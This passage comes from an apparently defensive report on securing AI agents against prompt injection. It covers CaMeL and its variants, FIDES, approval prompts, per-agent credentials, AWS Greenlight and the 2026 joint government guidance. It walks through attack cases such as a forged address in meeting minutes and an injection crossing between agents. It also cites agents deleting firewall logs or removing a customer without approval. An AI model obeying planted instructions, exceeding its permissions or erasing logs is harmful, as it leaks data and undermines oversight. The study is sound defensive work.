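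Willison himself called this solution "pretty bad", because it is complicated to build and makes the assistant worse to use. He learned from the CaMeL paper that it also had a security gap. If a task needs an email address from a document, the quarantined model has to find it, and an injection in the document can make it return the attacker's address. The privileged model then carries out the intended action but uses that address as the recipient.

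Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains how CaMeL deals with this:

- The privileged model turns the user's request into a program, written in a restricted version of Python.
- The program calls the quarantined model whenever it needs something from untrusted content, and can require the answer to have a set form, such as an email address.
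- An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and tags every value with where it came from and who may read it.
- Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy.

*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes the policies as small Python functions. Each one takes the requested tool call, its arguments and their tags, and returns a decision to allow or deny the call, with a reason.

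The tags are called capabilities, the same name as Hardy's remedy for the confused deputy. CaMeL keeps them in the interpreter, outside the models, so nothing a model writes can bypass them.

### A false address in the minutes

Suppose an employee tells the agent to send the notes to the colleague named in the minutes. The minutes are a shared document that an outside consultant can edit, and an attacker has used the consultant's account to replace the colleague's address with another one. The privileged model has not seen the minutes. It writes a program with four steps:

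1. Open the minutes.
2. Have the quarantined model extract the colleague's address from them.
3. Open the notes.
4. Email the notes to that address.

As the program runs, the interpreter tags the values:

| Value | Where it came from | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes | a document that outsiders can edit | everyone at the meeting |
| Address | the minutes | everyone at the meeting |
| Notes | the company's own files | the project team |

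If the attacker had also planted an instruction to send the customer list, it would not have changed the steps, because the program was already written when the system opened the minutes. The false address does reach step 4, where the policy for sending email applies. Suppose this policy permits a recipient only if the address is on a trusted list or belongs to someone who is allowed to read the attachment. The attacker's address meets neither condition, so the interpreter blocks the email or asks the employee to approve it.

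An ordinary permission check would have let the email through, because the agent is allowed to read the notes and to send mail. CaMeL's policy checks whether these notes may be sent to this recipient, a check that was missing in OMNI-LEAK.

### When the task relies on the untrusted value

The colleague's real address would have had the same tag as the false one, because both would have come from the minutes. If the colleague works for a new supplier and is not on any list, the policy cannot distinguish the honest request from the attack. It can block both, allow both or ask the employee. The employee told the agent to rely on the minutes, and a record of where a value came from cannot show whether the value is correct.

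The attacker could also choose an address that the policy accepts, such as another project member's. The notes would then go to the wrong colleague without breaking any rule.

An injection can also change the content of a permitted message. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that emails the day's schedule to the user's boss. A planted calendar entry cannot add a step or redirect the email, but it can rewrite the schedule the boss receives.

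For some tasks, an agent must read untrusted text to know which actions to take. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a request to complete the tasks due today in a to-do app. The paper also classifies the tasks in AgentDojo, the benchmark that most of this research uses, by whether the right steps depend on what the agent reads. They did in about 43% of the banking and messaging tasks, compared with 5% of the office tasks and 10% of the travel tasks.

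A program can handle simple cases with branches, for example by creating a calendar event if an email asks for a meeting. An attacker can trigger that branch with a fake request but cannot add a new branch. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues call this branch steering in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) and do not count it as a failure of the design. A company might count it as one if the branch makes a payment.

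CaMeL also trusts whatever the user types, so if an employee pastes in text from a malicious web page, that text goes directly to the privileged model. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) adds that information can leak without a forbidden tool call, for instance through the number of requests a program makes or whether it stops with an error.

### The cost in completed tasks

AgentDojo contains 97 harmless tasks in four simulated settings: office work, Slack messaging, banking and travel. It also defines 35 goals for attackers, who place injections in emails, files and web pages. Researchers measure how many tasks the agent completes and how many attacks succeed.

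The first version of CaMeL completed 67% of the tasks, according to Tallam and Miller. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran five newer models with no defence. Four completed 73% to 89% of the tasks, and the fifth, a small model, completed 23%.

*SecureClaw* (2026) reports a much lower task completion rate for CaMeL. In its test of CaMeL's released code on AgentDojo, none of 629 attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 29 of the 97 harmless tasks (30%). The paper's own defence completed 59. I would not take 30% as typical, because the test required adapting CaMeL's code to the benchmark and the paper was comparing CaMeL with its own system. But the result suggests that an organisation could lose many more tasks than the original figure implies.

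CaMeL reduces task completion less for stronger models. Peters-Gill and colleagues also tested it on AssetOpsBench, a benchmark in which an orchestrator delegates professional tasks to four specialists. Running CaMeL on every agent reduced task completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5.

Part of the loss occurs because the privileged model has to write code for results it will never see. An ordinary agent can read a database's reply and work out its format, but in CaMeL someone has to describe that format in advance. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add such descriptions to every tool in both benchmarks. The difficulty is greater for agents that operate a computer through its screen. In the version in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), the model writes one plan, with loops and branches for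 whatever may appear, before it sees the screen.

The design also uses more tokens. Tallam and Miller estimate that the second model doubles the number of model calls. For a task that involves checking ten emails, they expect a delay of more than ten seconds, based on the speed of GPT-4, which is now an old model. Using a smaller model for the quarantined work reduces the cost. Willison points out that this model could run on the user's own computer, so the company providing the privileged model would see only the request. That is an advantage because Moore found, using decoy secrets, that prompts had been stolen from providers.

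### Who writes the policies?

CaMeL's protection depends on the quality of its policies, which somebody has to write and maintain. Tallam and Miller warn that an organisation with hundreds of tools could end up with duplicated and inconsistent rules. Willison is nervous about any system that requires ordinary users to think about security policies. After two decades in application security, he still hasn't fully figured out AWS's permission system. He hopes for well-chosen defaults, and AgentCore's default role showed how much defaults matter.

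Nikolaou and colleagues built CaMeLoT, an extension of CaMeL that checks the privileged model's program before it runs. CaMeL checks each tool call only when the program reaches it, so a long task may use many model calls before a policy blocks its last step. CaMeLoT maps every path the program could take and tests the policies on each one. If a path fails, the privileged model receives it and tries to repair the program.

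This also allows rules about a whole task, which CaMeL cannot easily express. For example, a security team could require approval before an agent disconnects any computer from the network. If a program lacked the approval step, CaMeLoT would reject it before it ran. Because the map simplifies loops, CaMeLoT may block some safe programs. It cannot check facts known only while the program runs, such as who may read a particular file, so CaMeL's checks remain necessary.

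### FIDES, the design patterns and the Rule of Two

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, gives every piece of data two labels. One marks it as trusted or untrusted, and the other lists the people who may read it. Data derived from several sources is untrusted if at least one source is untrusted, and only people who may read all the sources may read the result. For example, if Ann, Ben and Cara may read one report and Ben, Cara and Dev may read another, only Ben and Cara may read a summary of both.

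Unlike CaMeL, FIDES lets the agent plan as it goes. It hides untrusted text from the planning model, which can open it if needed. Opening it makes the whole context untrusted, and the policy can then block later actions such as paying a bill. A quarantined model can sometimes avoid this by answering a narrow question about the text, such as whether any of three emails asks for a meeting, so that the planning model sees only a yes or no.

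Tests with GPT-4o, a 2024 model, measured the effects of hiding untrusted text and of policy checks separately. Without checks, an ordinary agent followed 152 injections and FIDES followed 21. With checks, neither followed any. But the checks reduced the ordinary agent's completion rate on banking tasks from 98.8% to 37.5%, and that of FIDES from 65% to 52.5%. The checks were therefore what stopped all the injections, while hiding untrusted text let the agent complete more tasks with the checks on.

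Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, some of whom also worked on CaMeL, present six patterns for building agents. They think general-purpose agents built on current kinds of language model are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees, so each pattern limits what the agent can do.

| Pattern | How it works | What injected outside text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | the model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | nothing to the choice of action |
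| Plan, then execute | the model fixes its tool calls before reading outside text | change what goes into those calls |
| Map-reduce | a separate model reads each document and returns, for example, only yes or no | give a wrong answer about its own document |
| Two models | the privileged model handles untrusted values only by name | change a value, such as an address |
| Code, then execute | the model writes a program, as in CaMeL | change values and content that the policy allows |
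| Context minimisation | the system removes the user's request from the prompt before the model writes its answer | influence the answer, since this pattern guards against the user's own text |

A company can use several of these designs at once. A shop's chatbot that only sends customers to the right help page could use an action selector, while an assistant that handles contracts would need something closer to CaMeL.

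Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is simpler to apply. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside.

An agent that needs all three should work under supervision, such as human approval. The rule resembles Willison's three conditions for data theft, but its last property also covers harm inside the organisation, such as deleted records. For a mail assistant, Meta suggests limiting it to mail from trusted senders, removing its access to private data, or restricting whom it can write to.

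Meta also allows an agent to switch properties during a session. It could research on the web first, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal files. An injection from the web may still be in its prompt, so it should also lose the ability to change records. With several agents, the rule has to apply to the whole system, as Willison's conditions do.

### CaMeL with several agents

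Peters-Gill and colleagues applied CaMeL to an orchestrator, a database agent and a notification agent, all using GPT-5.2. They asked the system to send a colleague, Julie, a summary of job applicants on Slack, and planted an instruction in the database to email the applicants' details to an outsider. The database agent and the orchestrator followed their programs. But the orchestrator included the summary in its written request to the notification agent, whose privileged model treated the request as coming from its user. That model then wrote a program that messaged Julie and also emailed the outsider.

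The planted text had become trusted when it passed from one agent to the next, as in the attacks on undefended agents. CaMeL did stop the OMNI-LEAK attack in all five trials, because the attack had to make the database agent run an extra query. But protecting each agent separately is not always enough. Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that if agents can use one result to write the next request, any hierarchy of two or more agents with an untrusted tool can let outside text choose an action.

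Their solution, multi-CaMeL, gives each handoff one channel for instructions, which the receiving agent's privileged model reads, and another for data, which that model can refer to by name but not read. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and the data keeps its tags when it is handed off. The orchestrator would therefore tell the notification agent to send "the provided content" to Julie and pass the summary through the data channel.

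To test this, they divided AgentDojo's tools among specialist agents and ran 949 attacks on each model. The table shows how many succeeded:

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL on each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0% |

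Every attack that got past CaMeL on individual agents had crossed from one agent to another as trusted text. Multi-CaMeL reduced task completion on AssetOpsBench by a further 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for the two strongest models.

Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite completed only 28% of the harmless tasks, so it may have been unable to carry out many of the attacks. Its low rate is therefore probably not evidence of good security. Fable 5 refused many harmless tasks, perhaps because it recognised a security benchmark, so its results are also hard to interpret.

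The researchers set no data policies in these tests, so the results show how well fixed programs resist new instructions but provide little evidence about false values like the address in the minutes. Multi-CaMeL assumes a strict hierarchy in which every agent uses the same two channels, which may be hard to arrange when the agents come from different suppliers.

### Trained resistance, filters and repeated attempts

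GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks without CaMeL, so it is unclear whether CaMeL is still worth the added complexity. Trained resistance and filters have a practical advantage because they let the agent change its plan after reading a document. A good filter can also stop most ordinary attacks. *CommandSans*, which deletes instructions to AI systems from tool results, reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 34% to 3% without making the agent less useful.

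But an attacker can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 1% and n = 100, this gives 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. With CommandSans's 3%, it gives 95%. Even for GPT-5.5's zero successful attacks in 949, the 95% confidence interval extends to 0.4%, a rate that would give an attacker a 33% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts.

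Real attempts are not independent. A model that detects an attack may refuse it every time, so repeating it does little for the attacker. But an attacker who learns from each failure may do better than the formula predicts.

VentureBeat reported figures from Anthropic's February 2026 system card, or safety report, for Claude Opus 4.6. When the model operated a computer through its screen without additional safeguards, a single prompt injection attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Within 200 attempts, at least one succeeded 78.6% of the time, or 57.1% with safeguards. If the attempts had been independent, the rate without safeguards would have passed 78.6% by the eighth attempt and come very close to 100% by the 200th, so some of the attacks evidently kept failing. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded, so a single rate for a model means little unless the setting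 is also given.

OpenAI's tests also found that GPT-5.6 rarely failed when an attack came directly through the chat but failed more often when it came through tools and outside content, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). The second route is the main concern for organisations that connect agents to their mail and files. Anthropic's models have improved since Opus 4.6 and resisted every attempt in the July 2026 test.

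A benchmark of fixed attacks can also make a defence look better than it is. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) notes that when researchers in 2025 adapted their attacks to each defence, they defeated most of the published filters and training methods they tested.

Resistant models are still useful alongside CaMeL, because its rules cannot stop an injection from making the quarantined model write a false summary. A model that resists the injection would summarise the document correctly. An organisation therefore has good reason to use both. If it can deploy only a filter, it should at least limit what the agent can send out and what the agent's credentials allow.

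### Asking a person

When a policy doesn't settle whether to allow an action, the system usually asks the user. This can work well, as the attacks on ServiceNow's agents succeeded only when tools ran without supervision. But in 2023 Willison expected users to learn to click "OK" to everything as fast as possible, because people use an assistant to avoid tedious work.

Some evidence supports this concern. Kolluri and colleagues cite research from 2011 and 2016 on people who see so many security prompts that they stop considering them carefully. That research predates today's agents, so it does not show how often people wrongly approve an agent's actions. Experts can also make mistakes when tired. Willison gives the example of Troy Hunt, a security researcher who fell for a phishing attack in 2025 while jet-lagged.

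Reducing the number of approval requests should help. Kolluri and colleagues counted agents' requests in completed AgentDojo tasks. With OpenAI's o3-mini, an agent that asked before every consequential action made about 48 requests, one that asked only when a call failed a label check made 32, and FIDES made 19. Their own agent, Prudentia, is also given the policies in advance and tries to plan around them. With o4-mini, Prudentia made 19 requests and FIDES made 37, though Prudentia completed slightly fewer tasks.

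Prudentia can also ask the user to approve a piece of text instead of each action based on it. If an email contains ten things to do, the user can approve the email once and let the agent carry out all ten. This saves effort, but because one approval covers everything in the email, the user has to notice anything malicious in it, including text that an attacker may have hidden from human readers.

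The researchers report no successful attacks in this setting, but they assume that a person would always refuse a harmful action. Their counts therefore measure how much work the labels save, but not how many attacks a busy employee would catch.

Attackers may also influence what the person sees. Kolluri and colleagues warn that approval requests need careful design for this reason, and suggest showing where the data came from with labels that an attacker cannot change. They leave the design to future work. Approval also fails if an attacker can bypass the request, as Zenity did with Claude's browser agent.

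Tallam and Miller would match the checks to the possible harm. An agent could read public data freely, but it would need a quick confirmation before using untrusted values to change the user's own files, and stronger approval before sending money or email. Most requests to the user would then be about actions where a mistake is hard to undo.

The person also needs a way to judge the request. In the example of the minutes, the message "Send the notes to your colleague?" would be nearly useless, because it hides the address, the one detail the attacker changed. A better request would include the full address and a note that it came from a document outsiders can edit. Employees who know the colleague's address would probably spot the false one. Others would have to check it somewhere other than the minutes, for example by phoning the colleague.

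## Separate identities and short-lived credentials for agents

When an agent sends an email, the mail service checks only the credential attached to the request. If several agents share one key, or an agent uses an employee's login, the service can't identify which agent made the request. Revoking a shared key to stop one agent also cuts off the others. The usual remedy is to give each agent its own identity, with credentials that soon expire.

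AWS previewed two controls for agents at its re:Invent conference in December 2026. IAM for agents extends Identity and Access Management, AWS's permission system, to individual agents. Greenlight checks an agent's tool calls against formally stated rules.

### What IAM for agents does

According to KBY Technologies, every agent and sub-agent gets its own credentials. AWS says an agent should have "no more access than the person it's working for". *AWS 強化雲端資安 讓 AI Agent 擁有獨立身分憑證* (林, 2026) describes how AWS issues credentials to agents. The identities follow SPIFFE, an open standard for identifying running programs. AWS's token service compares an agent's environment with a template and issues a credential if they match. This works for agents in AgentCore and for programs on EKS, Amazon's container service.

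The credentials are signed tokens, which last at most an hour, or certificates, which last 12 hours unless an administrator sets a shorter period. These limits would hinder an attacker who returns over several days more than one who takes the data quickly. The intruder who used a stolen Drift token against Cloudflare returned over five days but completed the main export in about four minutes.

IAM for agents is in free preview, and KBY Technologies found no date for its general release. AWS also announced AWS Assurance, a service that should help with compliance audits of agents, but has published few details about it.

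A separate identity limits an agent only if the permissions attached to it are narrow. AgentCore's old default role would have been just as dangerous if every agent had held its own copy. On 20 November, AWS created a ready-made policy named AgentRegistryFullAccess. IAMTrail's *AgentRegistryFullAccess* (2026) rates the policy as high risk because it lets the holder read any secret in AWS's Secrets Manager, though other settings in a customer's account may still block that access.

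Agents on an engineer's laptop are harder to separate from the engineer, because they normally use the engineer's own login. Steele (2026), in *Agent attribution via Trusted Identity Propagation*, shows a way to distinguish them in AWS's logs. Coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex attach a label with a session number to the programs they start. The company's login system can copy this label into the token, and AWS then logs which agent acted and in which session. Steele assumes that agents don't hide what they are, which is reasonable for an agent working normally. A hijacked agent might hide it, so a log entry without a label is weak evidence that a person acted.

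### Permissions that can shrink but not grow

AWS's principle requires a service to identify both the agent and the person the agent is working for. OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange, an internet standard from 2020, supports this. The agent sends the user's token and its own to an authorisation server, which returns a new token that names the user as the subject and the agent as the actor. If the agent delegates part of the task, the next agent can make a similar exchange, and its token can also list the earlier agents.

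Suppose Ann asks an orchestrator for a report on November's sales, and the orchestrator delegates the job to a reporting agent. The safest rule is to allow only what all three may do:

P(task) = P(Ann) ∩ P(orchestrator) ∩ P(reporting agent)

Each P is a set of permissions, and ∩ keeps only those that appear in every set.

| Permission | Ann | Orchestrator | Reporting agent | Allowed for this task |
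|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read sales records | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Save a report | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Read payroll | no | yes | yes | no |
| Delete old sales records | yes | no | yes | no |
| Email outsiders | yes | yes | no | no |

The reporting agent may read payroll when it works for the personnel department, but Ann can't use it to see her colleagues' salaries. Adding a third agent could remove permissions from the last column but never add any. The orchestrator could narrow the token further, for example to November's records.

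This rule would probably have stopped the attack on ServiceNow's agents if the agent that categorised tickets had been allowed only to read a ticket and set its category. The agent it recruited could not then have copied confidential text into the attacker's ticket. By default, both agents had the administrator's full rights.

The OMNI-LEAK attack would have been harder to stop. The employee was entitled to read the private table, and the system's agents needed access to it for other questions, so the intersection of their permissions would have included it. To block the attack, somebody would have had to work out that a question about Mark's department needed only the public table. The intersection also takes into account only the permissions of those who pass a task on, not those of an outsider whose text influences the task, which is why FIDES labels the text itself.

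Under a strict intersection, the orchestrator must hold every permission its specialists need, even if it never uses them, or the specialists can't do their work. An organisation can avoid this by letting the orchestrator delegate permissions it may not use itself, but that needs more elaborate rules.

Token exchange does not guarantee the intersection either. Under the standard, the authorisation server decides what each new token permits, and services must ignore earlier agents in the list when they decide on access. The server therefore has to calculate the intersection each time it issues a token.

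### Tokens for one service or one client

Allam (2026), in *How OIDC workload identity works*, points out that most API keys last a long time and often permit more than the job needs. Companies sometimes have no record of where they use a key, which makes it hard to revoke. Several companies, including Anthropic and Allam's own company, Trigger.dev, now accept signed tokens instead. Each token is valid for minutes and meant for a single service. The company that runs the software vouches for it, so the software needs no permanent key for the service it calls.

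A token can name the service it is for, and other services should then reject it. If an agent sends its calendar token to a malicious server, the server can't use it to open the payroll system, but may still be able to use it on the calendar. Binding the token to a private key held by the client prevents this, because the client must prove with each request that it has the key. An attacker who copies only the token can't do that, but one who can run code on the client may be able to use the key too.

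MCP's authorisation rules have restricted each token to one service since June 2025. When an agent requests a token, it must specify which MCP server the token is for, and that server must reject tokens issued for any other service. The server must not forward the agent's token to another service. If it needs data from a customer database, for example, it must get a separate token for that database. Otherwise the database could mistake the server for the agent, and the server could become a confused deputy.

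Authorisation is optional in MCP, and its authorisation rules cover servers that agents reach over the web. A server on the user's own computer normally takes its credentials from the local environment, often from the same environment variables that poorly written skills print. An employee could therefore have a well-protected connection to a supplier's MCP server but an exposed database password for a local one.

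### Keeping the credential away from the model

A short-lived token can still leak if the model sees it. A credential broker, which is software separate from the model, prevents this by adding the token to the agent's requests. When a reporting agent needs sales figures, for example, its model writes a tool call without a credential. The broker checks the agent's identity and whether the agent may make this request, obtains or looks up the token, and sends the request with the token to the sales database. The broker returns only the database's reply to the model.

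The broker must add a credential only to requests for the service it belongs to. If it added the sales token to any web request, an attacker could use an injection to direct a request to their own server and receive the token. The broker should also remove credentials from replies, since some services repeat parts of a request in their error messages.

A store that gives the agent's software a key on request offers less protection, because the agent may be able to read the key. Zenity's attack, for example, showed that AgentCore's default role could retrieve stored keys.

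Even with a perfect broker, a hijacked agent can misuse its access. It can request every customer's sales record without knowing the token, because the broker adds the token to any request its rules allow. But the attacker has to work through the agent and loses access when someone stops the agent. The broker can also limit how many records the agent requests, which it couldn't do if the attacker had an unrestricted key to use elsewhere.

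### Greenlight, and what a proof covers

Greenlight is AWS's attempt to stop some of the misuse that a valid credential still permits. AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, argued for it by saying that an agent that makes an error in 0.1% of its steps has about a 35% chance of completing 1,000 steps correctly (Mzekandaba, 2026, *AWS creates gateway to ‘trust’ AI agents*). The calculation, 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, gives about 37% and assumes that errors are independent and that the agent never corrects one. But Garman is right that even a low error rate matters much more in a long task.

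*AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (Pogorelec, 2026) explains that Greenlight blocks all tools and network destinations until a team allows them. A language model drafts further rules from the company's procedures, security standards and records of earlier tool calls. Automated reasoning, which uses logic to derive what follows from a set of rules and assumptions, then checks the rules for conflicts and loopholes. Before accepting a change, the team can see which past calls it would have blocked. A gateway or sandbox outside the agent's software enforces the approved rules, so the agent can't change them.

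AWS's *Latest AgentCore innovations help customers build, deploy, and scale production-ready AI agents* (2025) had announced a control outside the agent's code a year earlier. VentureBeat's *AWS goes beyond prompt level safety with automated reasoning in AgentCore* gives an example of a suitable rule, under which an agent may refund up to $100 and must pass larger requests to a person. An injection may cause the model to offer a larger refund, but the control will block it.

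Two $60 refunds would each satisfy that rule. According to the analyst Frank Dickson in CBINEWS's *AWS推出Greenlight* (2026), Greenlight can handle this case better because its rules can depend on what has already happened in the task. It also checks the possible orders of tool calls and looks for permissions that are harmless separately but dangerous together. A company could therefore cap a customer's total refunds at $100 and prove that no sequence of calls exceeds that limit.

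That proof would rest on assumptions that may be false. Greenlight assumes that tools correctly report what they did, so if the payment tool reported a successful refund as a failure, the total would be wrong. A rule written for one spelling of a value does not cover another, so a customer who appears under two spellings might receive $100 under each. Some checks are also inconclusive. Permission checks cover only the specified gateway, so the agent might still be able to reach another.

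The rule itself may also be wrong or incomplete. A $90 refund to an attacker would still be within the limit. Dickson comments that mathematics can prove that a rulebook is consistent, but not that it is right. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) similarly says of a related product that the quality of the results depends on how well the customer defines the policy. An instruction such as "use good judgement with upset customers" is hard to turn into a formal rule.

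*AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control* (Wheatley, 2026) reports AWS's claim that proofs make repeated testing unnecessary. This is reasonable for testing whether an approved rule can fail within the system Greenlight has modelled. Companies still need to test whether their tools behave as the model assumes and whether the rules let agents do useful work.

Greenlight is also in preview, and AWS has only announced plans to support multi-agent systems. A customer can't yet assume that a proof about one agent covers what happens when that agent delegates to another.

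### Microsoft, NIST and a proposal for OAuth

Microsoft released a preview of its version, Entra Agent ID, in May 2025. It gives each agent an identity in the same directory as employees and names a person or group as the agent's sponsor. The agent identity has no password of its own and gets tokens through a *blueprint*, a shared template that holds the credentials for agents of the same kind. An administrator can apply rules to all those agents together, but anyone who steals a blueprint's credentials may be able to act as any of them.

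In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) proposed a project to demonstrate how organisations could use existing standards, such as OAuth and SPIFFE, to identify agents, authorise their actions and trace those actions to a responsible person. NIST also asked for comments on how to limit the damage from prompt injection. Its concept paper is an early proposal and imposes no requirements.

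*Workload Authorization Grant* (Campbell et al., 2026) addresses a narrower problem, which is how an agent on one company's platform can get a token from another company's service. An administrator would tell the service once to trust the platform. The platform would then vouch for each new agent, and the service would apply its own rules. The proposal, whose authors include people at Anthropic and OpenAI, has no formal standing as a standard and covers only agents acting for themselves. A system that also needs to name the user would have to combine it with something like token exchange.

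### Is uncontrolled delegation the common cause?

AWS's public sector business argues that prompt injection, excessive agency and the disclosure of sensitive data share one cause, uncontrolled delegation (*AWS names uncontrolled delegation as the root flaw*, 2026). Excessive agency means giving an agent more tools, permissions or freedom than its task needs. On this argument, all three occur because someone gives an agent authority without limiting what it may do, whom it may act for and what it may pass on.

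The argument fits many attacks on multi-agent systems. ServiceNow's agents passed on an administrator's rights, and OMNI-LEAK's orchestrator passed on a task no employee had requested. The argument also explains why a narrow, temporary token reduces the harm from several different attacks.

It explains prompt injection itself less well. In David C's CV example, the hidden line can work even though the recruiter has delegated only one small task, with no access to other systems, because the weakness is in the model. Delegation determines how much damage the injection can do.

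Some leaks involve no delegation by an agent. A developer who publishes an API key in source code has exposed it before any agent runs. The intruders who copied Dragos's decoy keys had broken into model providers, and no agent had given them authority. If sending a prompt to a provider counted as delegation, so would almost any use of an outside supplier, and the argument would no longer help anyone choose a remedy. The remedies for these leaks are secret scanning, better security at the provider and fast revocation.

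AWS sells controls on delegation, so it has a commercial reason to describe the problem this way. Its argument is still useful for limiting damage, but it is too broad to explain the causes.

### Too many identities, and systems that accept only one

Suppose 1,000 employees each start five tasks a day, and each task uses an orchestrator and three specialists. If every agent gets a new identity for each task, the company creates 20,000 identities a day. Software can issue and retire them automatically from templates, but people still have to decide what each template permits. If they give all reporting agents the same broad access to save time, each agent will be identifiable in the logs, but a hijacked one could do as much harm as before. Agents that staff have set up without telling anyone won't have a template.

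Consent screens have a similar problem. An employee who connects four agents to five services might have to approve 20 requests, and may well start approving them without reading them. At Vercel, one such mistake was enough, when an employee granted "Allow All" permissions. Administrators can spare employees most of these screens by setting permissions centrally, but employees may then know less about what their agents can reach.

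Many older systems can't accept a token that names both a user and an agent. Some accept only a shared key, and others only a person's login. AWS partly solves this for desktop programs with WorkSpaces for AI agents, which lets an agent work through a program's screen as a person would. 최 (2026), in *'누구 대신 일했나' 남긴다⋯AWS, 기업용 AI 에이전트에 업무 과정 기록 기능 도입*, describes a new login method that authenticates the employee and the agent separately and records both. The agent gets temporary credentials for each session and works under the employee's existing permissions, so the company doesn't have to rebuild the program. But an agent with all of an employee's permissions may have far more access than its task needs.

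If a system accepts only a shared key, a broker can hold the key and apply separate limits to each agent before forwarding a request. This works only if agents can't reach the system by another route. The system will still record every request under the same account, so an investigator would have to match its log with the broker's to find out which agent made each request.

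## The 2026 joint government guidance and what an audit trail should record

Six government cybersecurity agencies published the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) as joint advice on 1 May 2026. Two are American, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the National Security Agency, and the others are from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Mayer Brown's *Multi Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a law firm summary, calls it the first cybersecurity guidance from these five countries specifically on AI agents.

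The agencies advise organisations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, and to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". Searching an employee's mail and contracts, as Microsoft 365 Copilot does, would probably not qualify. They also suggest considering alternatives to an agent, such as dropping a repetitive task that has little value. But they acknowledge that agents already work in critical infrastructure and defence, and they give a lot of advice about high-impact actions, so they evidently expect many organisations to use agents for riskier or more sensitive tasks.

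### Five groups of risk

| Risk group | What can go wrong | The agencies' example |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | an agent has more access than its job needs, or a thief uses its identity | an attacker takes over a minor tool that a procurement agent uses, and can then change contracts and approve payments |
| Design and configuration | the system checks permissions only at start-up, or separates agents poorly | a support agent relies on old permission checks, and an attacker moves from it to the agents that handle billing and refunds |
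| Behaviour | an agent pursues its goal in an unintended way, or follows a malicious request | an insider asks an update agent to install a patch and "clean up" the firewall logs, and it deletes them |
| Structure | errors and attacks spread through the connections between agents | agents accept each other's invented results, and one of them picks a malicious tool that compromises another |
| Accountability | nobody can establish which agent or decision caused an outcome | several agents handle a payment wrongly, and fragmented logs don't show where the mistake began |

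The groups overlap. For example, the update agent misbehaved, but it could delete the logs only because it had write access to the whole file system. The agencies treat prompt injection as a weakness that agents inherit from language models rather than as a separate group, and it can lead to harm in any of the five groups.

### Records that explain too little

TechNation lists "obscure event records" among the risks in its summary of the guidance, and CISA (2026) mentioned "accountability gaps" when it announced the document. The guidance gives several reasons for these problems. Agents may start sub-agents or delegate in long chains that operators can't see, and their tools may run outside the part of the system that the organisation monitors. Long prompts fill the logs with repeated text, which makes the important entries hard to find. If an attacker acts through a trusted agent, the log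 entries look legitimate.

The agencies' advice on logging includes these measures:

- Record agents' actions by default, and keep a unified log of all exchanges between agents.
- Record which tools an agent used and what information it retrieved, in a form that people can read.
- Log changes to identities and permissions, and keep a record of who delegated what to whom.
- Give agents no write access to the logs, and hold any request to delete log entries until a person has approved it.
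- Compare agents' reports with system logs, using several independent monitoring systems.

The last two measures are especially useful after an attack because they prevent a hijacked agent from erasing the evidence or supplying the only account of what happened. The agencies also recommend monitoring agents' internal reasoning. This may help catch a problem early, but the reasoning is weaker evidence afterwards.

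The document contains more than 100 recommended practices and does not rank them. It also doesn't specify which fields a log entry needs or how long to keep it.

### Expanding an agent's job gradually

The agencies advise organisations to begin with clearly defined, low-risk tasks and to increase an agent's access and autonomy in phases. Organisations should evaluate the agent regularly to decide when to expand or reduce its role. A company might first let an agent draft payments, then make payments that a person has approved, and finally pay small invoices from known suppliers without approval. If the agent paid the wrong account, the company could return to the previous phase.

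This approach depends on good records, because a company that doesn't know what its agent did in one phase can't judge whether the next is safe. It also protects better against ordinary mistakes than against attacks, because six months of correct payments are weak evidence of how the agent will respond to its first malicious email.

Even a low-risk task can affect other people. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes an AI assistant that booked gym classes in Australia further ahead than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list without its user's explicit approval, and could not reverse the removal. The month before, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) had advised organisations to log agents' actions and outcomes and to have a way to stop the agents. Later Australian guidance for government agencies calls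 for "auditable decision records", according to Digital Watch's *Australia issues guidance for government use of agentic AI*.

### What other security frameworks cover

The six agencies recommend using existing lists of threats when planning a deployment, but concede they may miss some attacks unique to agents. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, March 2026) had already compared 16 security frameworks with 193 threats to multi-agent systems to measure such gaps.

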